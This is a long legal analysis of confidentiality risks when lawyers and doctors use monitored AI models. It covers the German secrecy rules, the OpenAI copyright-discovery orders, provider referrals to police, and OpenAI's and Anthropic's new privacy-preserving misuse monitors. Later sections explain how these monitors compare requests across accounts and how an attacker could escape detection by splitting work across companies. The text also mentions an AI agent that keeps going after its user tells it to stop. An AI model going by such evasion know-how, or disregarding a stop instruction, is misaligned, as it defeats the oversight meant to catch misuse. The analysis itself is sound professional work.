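Under section 203 of the German Criminal Code, lawyers, doctors, tax advisers and other listed professionals who reveal a secret without authority face up to a year in prison or a fine. This was a serious problem for any lawyer whose IT company could see client files, and parliament changed the law in 2017. The bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/11936*, also amended the statutes for notaries, patent attorneys, tax advisers and auditors.

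Professionals may now give outside helpers access to secrets as far as the work requires. BRAK, the federal bar, confirmed that a lawyer who stays within these limits does not breach the duty of secrecy. In return, the reform extended criminal liability to the helpers, as an expert told the Deutscher Bundestag. A lawyer can also be punished for failing to bind a helper to secrecy if the helper then reveals a secret.

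Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Inanspruchnahme von Dienstleistungen*, guidance from the Hamburg bar, explains that under section 43e of the lawyers' statute, the lawyer must choose the provider carefully and sign a contract that warns the provider of the criminal penalties. The provider may learn secrets only as far as needed to perform the contract. It may use other people only if the contract permits this, and it must bind them to secrecy in writing. According to Rechtsanwaltskammer München's *Outsourcing von Anwaltskanzleien*, the lawyer must stop working with a provider at once if the provider can't be relied on to keep these terms.

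A lawyer does not usually need the client's consent to use an outside provider, but does need it when the service directly serves a single case. Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf's *Merkblatt zu § 43e BRAO* (2018) lists IT companies, translators and detectives among possible providers. A model that the whole firm uses every day looks more like the IT company, while a tool used to analyse the evidence in one trial looks more like the detective. The lawyer should therefore get the client's consent before using the trial tool.

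### A safety reviewer outside Germany

Suppose a Munich lawyer's prompt goes to a data centre in Frankfurt, a classifier flags it, and an employee in Texas opens it. The lawyer first has to show that this access was necessary for the service. The standard must be looser than whether the lawyer could have worked without the service at all, because most cloud services would fail that test, and *Geheimnisschutzrechtliche Grenzen und datenschutzrechtliche Implikationen des Cloud Computing in der anwaltlichen Praxis* (Thielen, 2026) describes them as almost unavoidable in legal work. A provider can say that it would not offer the model without human review. That answer is weak if it also sells an approved arrangement with no routine review, because the lawyer could have used that instead.

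The employee's location is a separate problem, because section 43e allows services abroad only where secrets have protection comparable to Germany's, unless the particular secrets do not need it. The server is in Frankfurt, but the employee performs part of the service in Texas. No general US law makes it a crime for a vendor's employee to reveal the secrets of a lawyer's client, and German prosecutors might struggle to prosecute someone there. A written promise of secrecy helps, but it probably does not give a defendant's confession comparable protection.

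Microsoft uses reviewers inside the European Economic Area for models deployed there, which fits the German rule much better. The lawyer still has to sign the secrecy contract and justify the need for human review. The safest choice is a service in which nobody abroad can open the text.

### The same flag under each regime

The table covers cases where the professional has signed whatever contract the law requires and the client or patient has not consented to anything further.

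| Regime | Automated scoring | Reading by the provider's employee | Unrequested report to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, ordinary records | Allowed if the contract permits it | Arguably allowed as management, limited to the minimum necessary | Only if a law requires it, or if the contract and an exception such as serious threat both permit it |
| HIPAA, psychotherapy notes | Doubtful | More doubtful | Only under a few exceptions, including serious threat |
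| Addiction-treatment records | Allowed as part of the service | Uncertain | Generally needs a court order |
| US tax-return information | Probably allowed for processing in the United States | Doubtful if the provider counts as a preparer | Allowed for suspected crimes |
| German lawyers' secrets | Allowed as far as necessary | Only if necessary; abroad, only with comparable protection | Potentially a crime unless a legal duty or justification applies |

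The regimes differ most over reports to the police. Under HIPAA's management exception, a provider may pass patient information to an outsider only if the law requires it or the outsider promises to keep it confidential. A detective gathering evidence will not make that promise. OpenAI's 2024 contract was looser because it also allowed any handling of patient information "as otherwise permitted by applicable law".

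The tax rules restrict reading for a new purpose more tightly than HIPAA does, but Treasury regulations let a preparer report a suspected crime to the authorities, even if the suspicion proves wrong. Section 7216 therefore offers little protection to a client who admits hiding income.

If the defence lawyer in the computer-crime case practised in Germany, her client would have the strongest protection of all these people against such a report. An employee of the provider who sent her prompt to the police could be prosecuted. German law requires anyone who learns of certain planned crimes, such as murder, to warn the authorities or the intended victim, but that duty would not cover last year's break-in because it has already happened.

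## When a monitored conversation reaches courts or the police

No HIPAA contract or German secrecy law protects what most people type into a chatbot. A court can order the provider to hand over their stored conversations. The provider can also report conversations to the authorities without being asked, which is called proactive referral. The best-known court orders come from a copyright dispute that did not involve ordinary ChatGPT users.

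### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times, other news organisations and a group of authors are suing OpenAI in the federal court in Manhattan for training its models on their work. They also want to show that ChatGPT reproduces that work in its answers, and the evidence for that is in other people's conversations. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all of these conversations, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete.

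OpenAI made no commitment to preserve its output logs, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case, upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used the model to infringe copyright. Lawyers have legitimate reasons to delete chats containing what a client told them, but the order made no exception for them.

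According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under ZDR. A lawyer with a Pro account who deleted a client's chat in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by the end of July, but OpenAI had to keep it.

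Wang made clear at a hearing on 27 May that she had excluded enterprise customers from her order to stop deleting conversations. OpenAI stored their conversations, so a judge in another case could decide differently. Covering zero data retention (ZDR) traffic would be a much bigger step, because a judge would have to make the provider start recording text it normally discards.

The parties later negotiated an end to the order. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that Wang approved the agreement on 9 October, ending the general duty as of 26 September. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI still had to keep much of the data it had already set aside. In October, it wrote that it was holding limited data from April to September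 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

### Twenty million conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted to read a sample of conversations. They first proposed more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers. It therefore came from older chats that OpenAI still had in storage, not from those it had kept under the May order.

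In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only conversations connected with the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs estimated that these made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample, or roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. She reasoned that the other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles and books. On that reasoning almost any stored conversation, even one about a divorce, could be relevant to a lawsuit over how people use a model.

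In its brief asking Stein to reverse Wang, OpenAI (2025) wrote that all parties agreed the sample contained privileged material belonging to users who had no opportunity to object. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove private facts such as a medical history or a trading strategy. Removing names may not hide who wrote the text, either. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs. The newspaper, unlike the users, had lawyers in court, who had claimed reporters' privilege for the logs.

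Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that Wang had given enough weight to privacy. He pointed to the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the logs. He also held that she did not have to choose the least burdensome method.

OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals-court decision about wiretapped calls. That court refused to give a regulator thousands of conversations, many between innocent people, until a judge had limited the disclosure to relevant ones. Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) quotes him contrasting those calls with ChatGPT conversations,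 "which users voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI".

The contrast with a secret wiretap is fair, but people also give their e-mail to Google voluntarily, so voluntary disclosure does little to show how private a conversation with a chatbot is. Stein also had no user's claim of privilege to decide. He was reviewing whether Wang had balanced privacy against the plaintiffs' need for evidence, and courts do not do that balancing when a communication is privileged. A few weeks later, in *Heppner*, Rakoff relied on the ruling to support the much stronger conclusion that a user could not expect confidentiality at all.

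A lawyer could easily have had a conversation in the sample and would probably never find out. OpenAI held tens of billions of chats. If it held 40 billion, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected, and a lawyer with 500 chats had about a 22% chance that at least one was included.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that the 20 million conversations were so heavily redacted that the court called them unusable, according to a Ukrainian news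 report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If that is right, redaction thorough enough to protect the users may have made the sample useless as evidence, and a court that wants usable evidence will be tempted to order less redaction.

### Safety logs in unrelated lawsuits

A provider's reason for keeping a record hardly matters in American civil litigation. A party can request relevant material that its opponent possesses or controls, and can subpoena material from people and companies outside the case. The judge considers whether a request is proportionate. A newspaper with a copyright claim, a spouse in a custody dispute or a former business partner could therefore, in principle, obtain a log that a provider keeps only to catch people who write malicious software.

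In 2025, Wang's order made OpenAI keep the text in API customers' abuse logs, which it would ordinarily have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI had logged the text for safety monitoring, but now had to keep it indefinitely for a dispute about newspaper articles.

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its newest models creates a similar stock of text. Axios quotes the company predicting that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention. A preservation order could require Anthropic to keep that text past the 30 days, because the company's promise to delete it has an exception for legal requirements. Anthropic has already produced conversations in a copyright case brought by music publishers. The sample was five million records, though OpenAI notes that Anthropic had offered it voluntarily.

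Privilege can still block a demand, but somebody has to claim it. John Recchio successfully challenged the subpoena in *Assini*, but a user whose chat is one of 20 million records without names has no chance to do the same. The provider can object in general terms, as OpenAI did, but it does not know which conversations are privileged, and it cannot waive a privilege that isn't its own. If a court orders the provider to hand over a conversation, that should not count as a waiver by the client, who took no part in it. An opponent would argue, as prosecutors did against Heppner, that the conversation was never confidential.

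### Tumbler Ridge and Lee County

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence. Its staff reviewed the account but found no credible and imminent plan, so the company did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The monitoring had detected the conversations, but they had not met OpenAI's criteria for a report. After the killings, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made those criteria more flexible.

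A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County sheriff's office, and the next night that she had bought a gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company alerted the police in September 2026. Deputies arrested her at home on a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She told them she used Claude like a diary. In early October, Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

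Providers are also under pressure to report more. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that he was issuing subpoenas for OpenAI's internal material on users' threats and on how the company reports crimes. A company that expects to be blamed more often for failing to report an attacker than for reporting a lawyer by mistake has a reason to lower its threshold for reporting.

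### The Stored Communications Act

US law lets a provider report an emergency but does not generally require it to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids covered providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. The emergency exception lets a provider share communications relating to an emergency with the government if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

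Other exceptions cover disclosure with consent, disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, and disclosure of messages that the provider came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. An AI company that runs every prompt through a classifier to look for misuse would struggle to show that it found a message inadvertently, as the last exception requires.

The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether it covers chatbots. It covers services through which people send and receive communications, but a prompt to ChatGPT doesn't go to another person. It also covers companies that store or process data for the public, which better describes an AI provider. But it protects text held by these companies only if they hold it solely to provide storage or processing and may not use the contents for other services. Conversations probably fail that test if a consumer contract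 lets the provider train on them. They might also fail if the contract lets the provider search them for dangerous users, though the provider could argue that safety checks are part of the processing. Conversations on a business account with no training and no human review have the best claim to protection.

OpenAI's December 2025 brief did not cite the Act, although the Act would have been a useful defense if it clearly applied to ChatGPT. If the Act does not apply, neither do its limits on voluntary reports. The provider could then report a suspected theft as freely as a planned murder, unless its contract or another law, such as HIPAA, prevented it.

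The Constitution adds little protection when a company searches its own records and calls the police on its own initiative, because the warrant rule in *Warshak* restrains the government and ordinarily does not apply to the company.

### What six companies publish about referral

A provider's public documents are the only place users can learn when it will report them. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, October 2026) examines 27 of these documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. It starts from the theory of contextual integrity, under which the norms of the setting that information came from determine whether passing it on is appropriate. For example, patients expect a doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist but not with their employer.

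From the rules for counselling, online posts and private messages, they derived eight criteria for a justified referral:

- serious harm to life or physical safety;
- harm that is about to happen;
- an identifiable person, place or group at risk;
- a human decision, based on facts in the conversation and on factors published beforehand;
- a recipient suited to the risk, so that self-harm does not go to the police;
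- no more information than necessary;
- separate control by the state over using the conversation to punish the user;
- notice of the criteria beforehand, and preferably notice of the referral afterwards.

They allow a few exceptions. For example, someone who has bought a weapon and scouted a building may be dangerous even without having named a date. A company could report that person if it had published the exception in advance and a human had confirmed that the person had the intent and the means.

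No company disclosed the specific facts that lead it to make a referral, required an identifiable target or promised to tell users afterwards. OpenAI came closest to meeting these criteria. Its safety notice limits referrals to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others and describes review by trained staff. But the notice also says OpenAI may act when the user has not stated a target, means or time. Separately, the company's privacy policy allows it to share data with governments to protect property and in connection with violations of law. OpenAI does not say which document prevails. Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to the safety notice. If the privacy policy prevails instead, no company limits its reports to risks to life or physical safety.

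The study is limited because three of its authors did all the scoring, although they agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments, and because companies may apply stricter rules internally than they publish. A business contract may also promise more than these general policies. Even so, professionals have to decide what to type based on what the provider has put in writing, and for most of the six companies that is not enough to predict whether a conversation will be reported.

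### When professionals may break confidence

Lawyers, doctors and therapists also have exceptions for preventing harm, but these are generally more specific about when they apply. Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets a lawyer disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, even if the harm is not immediate. One example in the comments is a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, which may make people ill much later. Some states, including Florida and Illinois, require lawyers to disclose information to prevent such harm.

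The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. No one warned her or her family, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's statute now ties the duty to a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

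HIPAA's serious-threat rule lets a doctor or hospital disclose patient information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. They must disclose it to someone able to help, which can include the target of the threat. The rule presumes good faith if they relied on actual knowledge or a credible account.

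The crime-fraud exception removes privilege but does not permit anyone to report anything. A judge decides whether the client sought advice for a crime or fraud, which is not what a safety classifier measures. The defence lawyer's prompt in the computer-crime case may get a very high score because it contains malicious code, but the exception does not apply because the client wants a defence for something already done. If a client asks a lawyer to help word a false invoice, the request is not privileged, but the classifier may not flag it.

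The table compares the ABA template and HIPAA's threat rule with the policies that Cheon and colleagues analysed. State law, other HIPAA exceptions and business contracts can change the answers.

| What the conversation reveals | Lawyer | Doctor | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to kill a named witness next week | May report | May report | May report |
| Violent talk with no stated target or date | Only if death or serious injury is reasonably certain | Only if the threat is serious and imminent | OpenAI may report if it finds the risk imminent and credible; most others set no such limit |
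| A plan to steal from a company, without using the lawyer's services | May not report | Threat rule does not apply | Anthropic's terms extend to serious harm to property |
| A break-in last year | May not report | Threat rule does not apply | Microsoft may report crimes against its customers; Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" |

The last row matters most to the defence lawyer. Her client has told her how he got into a company's network, and she has to keep that secret. Under its published policy, Microsoft may report "some limited information" to law enforcement if a customer is the victim of a crime. Many companies use Microsoft's software, so the company in the indictment could well be a customer. It is unclear whether Microsoft would ever report a defence lawyer's prompt on that basis, and its contract with her firm might forbid it, but the policy has no exception for lawyers.

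A lawyer also loses control over when a client's threat is assessed. If a client says in anger that he'd like to hurt a witness, she can question him, calm him down and decide whether the danger is real. If she types his words into a monitored model to ask what her ethical duties are, someone who has never met the client may make that judgment before she does. Therapists have the same problem when they enter their notes into a monitored model, because patients describe violent thoughts that they never act on.

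### Whether a report waives the client's privilege

A provider that calls the police acts for itself, not for the client who holds the privilege, so its report should not waive the privilege, just as a burglar's sale of the client's letters would not.

A 1997 decision by Massachusetts's highest court, *Purcell v. District Attorney*, supports this. A maintenance man who faced eviction told Jeffrey Purcell, a legal-aid lawyer, that he was going to burn down the building. Purcell warned the police, who found materials for starting a fire. Prosecutors then wanted Purcell to testify about what the man had said. The court agreed that the ethics rules had allowed the warning, but it did not treat the warning as ending the privilege. Prosecutors could have the testimony only if the conversation fell outside the privilege for another reason, such as the crime-fraud exception. If a lawyer's own deliberate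 report does not end the client's privilege, a report by the lawyer's software supplier should not end it either.

Prosecutors have a better argument, which does not depend on the report. They can argue that the user accepted terms allowing the provider to disclose conversations, and so either had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality or gave up the privilege by sending the messages. Rakoff reasoned this way in *Heppner* without finding that Anthropic had disclosed anything.

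The strength of the argument should depend on how broadly the provider's terms allow disclosure. Published rules allow lawyers to report a client's plan to kill someone, yet lawyer-client conversations are still considered confidential. A provider whose contract allows disclosure only in life-threatening emergencies has reserved much the same power. A provider that may report harm to property, or anything else at its sole discretion, has reserved far more power than a lawyer could. The lawyer also has a duty to keep everything else secret, while a consumer provider may owe only what its privacy policy promises.

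It also matters who accepted the terms. Heppner used Claude himself, so prosecutors could hold him to Anthropic's policy. In the computer-crime case, the lawyer's firm accepted them, so the client can argue that he waived nothing. Prosecutors would answer that he let her choose her tools, or that he agreed to this one after she explained the monitoring. But agreeing to the use of a monitored service for legal work does not authorize giving his account of events to the police, and a careful consent form should say so.

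A provider's access to chats can matter to both threat charges and claims of privilege. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat statutes require a message that reaches, or could be viewed by, another person, and that it is unsettled whether words typed only to a model qualify. To meet that requirement, prosecutors have reason to stress that the provider's employees can read the chat. The same fact helps them argue that the chat was not confidential. The woman in Florida probably has no privilege to lose, since nothing in the reports suggests that she was writing for a lawyer. A client who types an angry note for his lawyer into the same chatbot could face both arguments.

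Delay hurts the client because courts that consider accidental disclosures, like the Virginia judge in the case of the insurer's shared folder, look at how quickly the privilege holder acted. Five of the six companies say they notify users of government requests, at least as a general rule, but none promises to notify them when the company itself refers a conversation to the authorities. A defence lawyer might first learn of a referral months later, when prosecutors disclose their evidence. Any delay should be counted from when she finds out, but she would be wise to object that day and ask for someone outside the prosecution team to review the material.

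A successful privilege objection keeps the prompt itself out of evidence, but courts have been reluctant to exclude other evidence merely because investigators found it by following up a privileged conversation. If the reported prompt mentions where the client hid a second laptop, the police may still be able to use the laptop as evidence.

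## Monitoring without a copy that provider staff can read

A provider can give a court or the police only what it holds. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have each introduced a way to search for misuse across many requests without letting their staff read the text. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP), the content stays with the customer, or with OpenAI in encrypted form, and OpenAI's staff receive only a category and a severity. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the records are stored in the customer's cloud account and the alerts go to the customer's staff. Both are alternatives to plain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no text to search.

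### The case for comparing requests

Under ZDR the provider keeps no text, so a classifier can examine only the request that has just arrived. That request may be long, because the customer's software normally has to resend the earlier messages with each new question. But the classifier has no access to yesterday's conversation, or to one from another account.

The providers argue that some misuse is visible only across those conversations. OpenAI's examples are people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic adds the use of stolen passwords. Someone who has taken over a bank's account appears to be the bank until somebody notices that the traffic has changed.

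An example with invented numbers supports their argument. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that an attacker is five times as likely as anyone else to send each of six kinds of request, such as one for a password-guessing script. One such request raises the odds to 5 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.05%. If the requests are independent, all six together multiply the original odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, which raises the probability to about 61%.

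The defence lawyer in the computer-crime case may well send the same six requests, and the same calculation would then show that she is probably an attacker. A longer record can also clear her. If her messages discuss an indictment, and people with innocent reasons are 100 times as likely as attackers to do that, the probability that she is an attacker falls to about 1.5%. It would actually fall by less, because attackers can paste in a fake indictment.

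Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026 by requiring 30 days' storage for its newest models. It says business customers generally understood the reason, but many found the rule difficult because adding another company that holds sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts.

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August and presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic announced EFS in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to concede to customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to go public.

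### A flagged prompt under plain ZDR

Under plain ZDR, if a classifier scores the defence lawyer's prompt about the seized program above its threshold, the provider blocks the answer or lets it through, then discards the text so that none of its employees can open the prompt later. The provider may keep a record of which classifier flagged the prompt, when and how strongly, as in OpenAI's health contracts.

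If an opponent subpoenas the provider a month later, the provider has no conversation to produce. The 2025 order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats did not cover zero data retention (ZDR) traffic.

ZDR does not cover every function. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, for example, it excludes batch processing, which runs many requests together. A firm that summarises 10,000 exhibits overnight this way can leave copies on OpenAI's servers until the firm deletes them, even with ZDR switched on. If the model sends text to another company's online tool, that company's retention terms apply.

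### The same prompt under Private Safety Processing

To use "ZDR with PSP", one of the two forms of PSP that OpenAI offers, the law firm has to set up storage that it controls and meet further technical requirements. If OpenAI's automated system examines the lawyer's prompt together with related ones and finds a pattern that looks like work on an attack tool, the firm gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity, such as "cyber misuse, high", and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. The firm can look up the prompt in its own records, see that it is defence work, and choose to send OpenAI some of the text.

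Under "Private Retention with PSP", formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. These logs can contain flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. The lawyer's prompt would therefore stay with OpenAI, though OpenAI excludes it from human review unless the law requires it.

A customer with ZDR may end up under Private Retention without asking for it. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer, after written notice. The documentation does not limit this power to cases of severe risk, although it does set that limit for Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI's staff read flagged text. A firm that receives notice of either change should stop sending client material to the affected models until it has reassessed them.

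It is also unclear who can decrypt the logs. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to any content it stored under PSP, and that its staff would have no copy. The documentation describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted but does not say who holds the keys. If only the customer held them, OpenAI's staff could not do a legally required review without the customer's help. The exception for such reviews may refer only to suspected child-abuse images, which staff check under every arrangement, but as written it could also cover a court order. A law firm should get a written answer about the keys before relying on this option.

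Under the documentation, hospitals with a HIPAA contract can also keep sending patient information under Private Retention or Safety Retention, once OpenAI has set up their accounts. A hospital that chose OpenAI because nobody at OpenAI could read its prompts could therefore end up, after notice, on terms that let OpenAI employees read flagged charts.

### The same prompt under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

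With EFS, the record of the lawyer's conversation goes into the firm's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where the firm's encryption keys, access rules and audit log apply. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of recent traffic for patterns that suggest work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or use of the firm's stolen passwords. If the lawyer's prompts match such a pattern, the firm gets an alert, and someone there decides whether it is a false alarm.

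The Stack reported that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they gain control over where it is kept and who can open it. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A firm that turns on its own storage but not fully automated review may still have records that Anthropic's reviewers can read. A lawyer told that the firm "has EFS" therefore needs to ask which of the three it has turned on.

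The security chiefs of several large American banks helped design the system. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to know who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access and when a person may look. Anthropic's announcement covers the data and keys in fair detail but is vaguer about what Anthropic learns from a flag and what happens if a customer ignores one. OpenAI has at least stated that it receives a flag's category and severity.

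The table assumes that an EFS customer has switched on all three options. It leaves out the exception for child-abuse images.

| Arrangement | Where the text is after the answer | What the software compares | Who can read a flagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ZDR | The provider keeps none | Nothing beyond the current request | Nobody at the provider |
| ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Related requests | The customer |
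| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Related requests | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| EFS | The customer's cloud account | A rolling window of traffic | The customer |

In every row the customer may also keep its own chat history.

### Availability in December 2026

By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed both forms of PSP beside plain ZDR. ZDR itself still needs OpenAI's approval.

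Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases. Firms apply through a form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but completing it does not guarantee access. The temporary ZDR offer for the Fable models still covers eligible customers' internal business applications. According to Anthropic's support page, the company may change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

A tool that a firm's lawyers use to draft briefs with Fable is probably an internal application, but a chatbot that the firm offers to its clients probably isn't. Some products built on Claude may pass ZDR on to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic, so a small firm might get it through a legal research service. On Amazon's cloud, the temporary offer is due to end on 31 December. A firm that uses Fable there and does not have EFS by then may have to accept 30 days' storage or go back to an older model.

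Neither system covers consumer accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that PSP excludes ChatGPT Free, Plus, Go and Pro, to which ZDR never applied. Anthropic's June rule still covers subscribers outside its enterprise plans. These designs do not help a sole practitioner with a Pro subscription or a defendant who works through his case on a personal account.

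The companies have published little about how well the monitoring works. OpenAI's August post and Anthropic's announcement give no error rates or alert threshold, and Anthropic does not give the length of its rolling window. When OpenAI previewed PSP, The Next Web noted that the technical detail was not public. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper.

A customer also needs a way to check that the software sends out only what the provider has described. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely workable but thinks verification is the hard part. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something, so a customer should ask what the system stores even when the provider keeps no prompts.

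*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among the difficulties, along with appeals and incidents. A firm that vetted the monitoring software in October would have to vet it again if OpenAI changed it in November.

### Appeals without the text

Suppose OpenAI suspends the law firm because of repeated "cyber misuse, high" labels. Under ordinary abuse monitoring, an employee could open the prompts, notice the indictment and clear the account, perhaps before the lawyer knew of any problem. Under PSP or plain ZDR, nobody at OpenAI can open the prompts, so the lawyer has to prove that her work is legitimate, and much of her best evidence is confidential.

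She could start by giving OpenAI her bar registration and the public docket number of the case. Even these would reveal which client the prompts concern. Rule 1.6 protects that information, but it lets her disclose what she reasonably needs to carry out the representation. If that isn't enough, she could send the questions she asked about the code and leave out what her client told her. The questions are her own work product, and showing them to OpenAI should not waive that protection, because OpenAI is not her adversary.

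Sending the client's story in an appeal would be much riskier, because the lawyer would be deliberately giving it to a person outside the case, whereas no person learns the secret when a classifier scans a prompt. She would need the client's informed consent, which an opponent could then cite as the client's waiver of privilege. A careful lawyer would keep technical questions and the client's story in separate conversations from the start, so that she can show the technical questions without revealing the story.

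A provider could make these appeals easier by recording in advance that a customer is a criminal-defence practice and adjusting its thresholds for that customer. This would reduce false alarms without anyone reading more text, but it would also make such firms' accounts more attractive to thieves.

### Investigating a real attack

The designs work best against someone who has stolen a customer's password. The customer's security team is the right recipient for the alert because it knows who should be using the account and has good reason to stop the intruder.

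These arrangements work badly if the customer is the attacker. The full alert then goes to the person it describes, who also controls the stored evidence. OpenAI's staff can close the account based on the label, but they can't read the prompts to find out which company the attacker was targeting, so they can't warn it. The eligibility checks reduce this danger, since a provider is less likely to approve a criminal gang than a bank. The same danger is probably also a reason to exclude consumer accounts, where the provider often knows little about the user.

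An attacker could also spread the work across stolen accounts at several companies. Both providers say they want to find misuse across accounts, but if each company's records are stored separately under separate keys, the software needs a way to compare them, and the providers do not explain in their announcements whether it has one. Without it, an attacker who sends two suspicious requests from each of three companies would avoid the pattern that six requests from one company would show. If the software does compare customers' records, a law firm will want to know what information about its prompts leaves its storage for the comparison.

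In August, Gogia described Anthropic and OpenAI as disagreeing about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to receive an alert and the customer to keep the content. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position and accepted that it will understand some attacks less well.

### Alerts about the firm's own lawyers

The new designs also move the work of reviewing flags to the customer. To use invented figures, if a firm's 300 lawyers each send 40 requests a day and the software wrongly flags 0.2% of them, the firm gets 24 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes four hours. Software that looks only for serious patterns might produce far fewer false alarms, but without published error rates a firm can't plan for the review work.

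It also matters who does the review. A law firm's own security analyst works under the firm's supervision, and a lawyer can normally let support staff see client material when their work requires it. That is easier to defend than review by the provider's staff. But many firms hire an outside company to watch their alerts, and its analysts would be third parties too. The firm would need to bind them to confidentiality and check where they work.

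Even within the firm, the alert must not reach employees barred from the case because of a conflict of interest. A protective order may restrict who can read the other side's documents, so an analyst who opens an alert quoting a confidential exhibit may need to be on the order's list of permitted readers.

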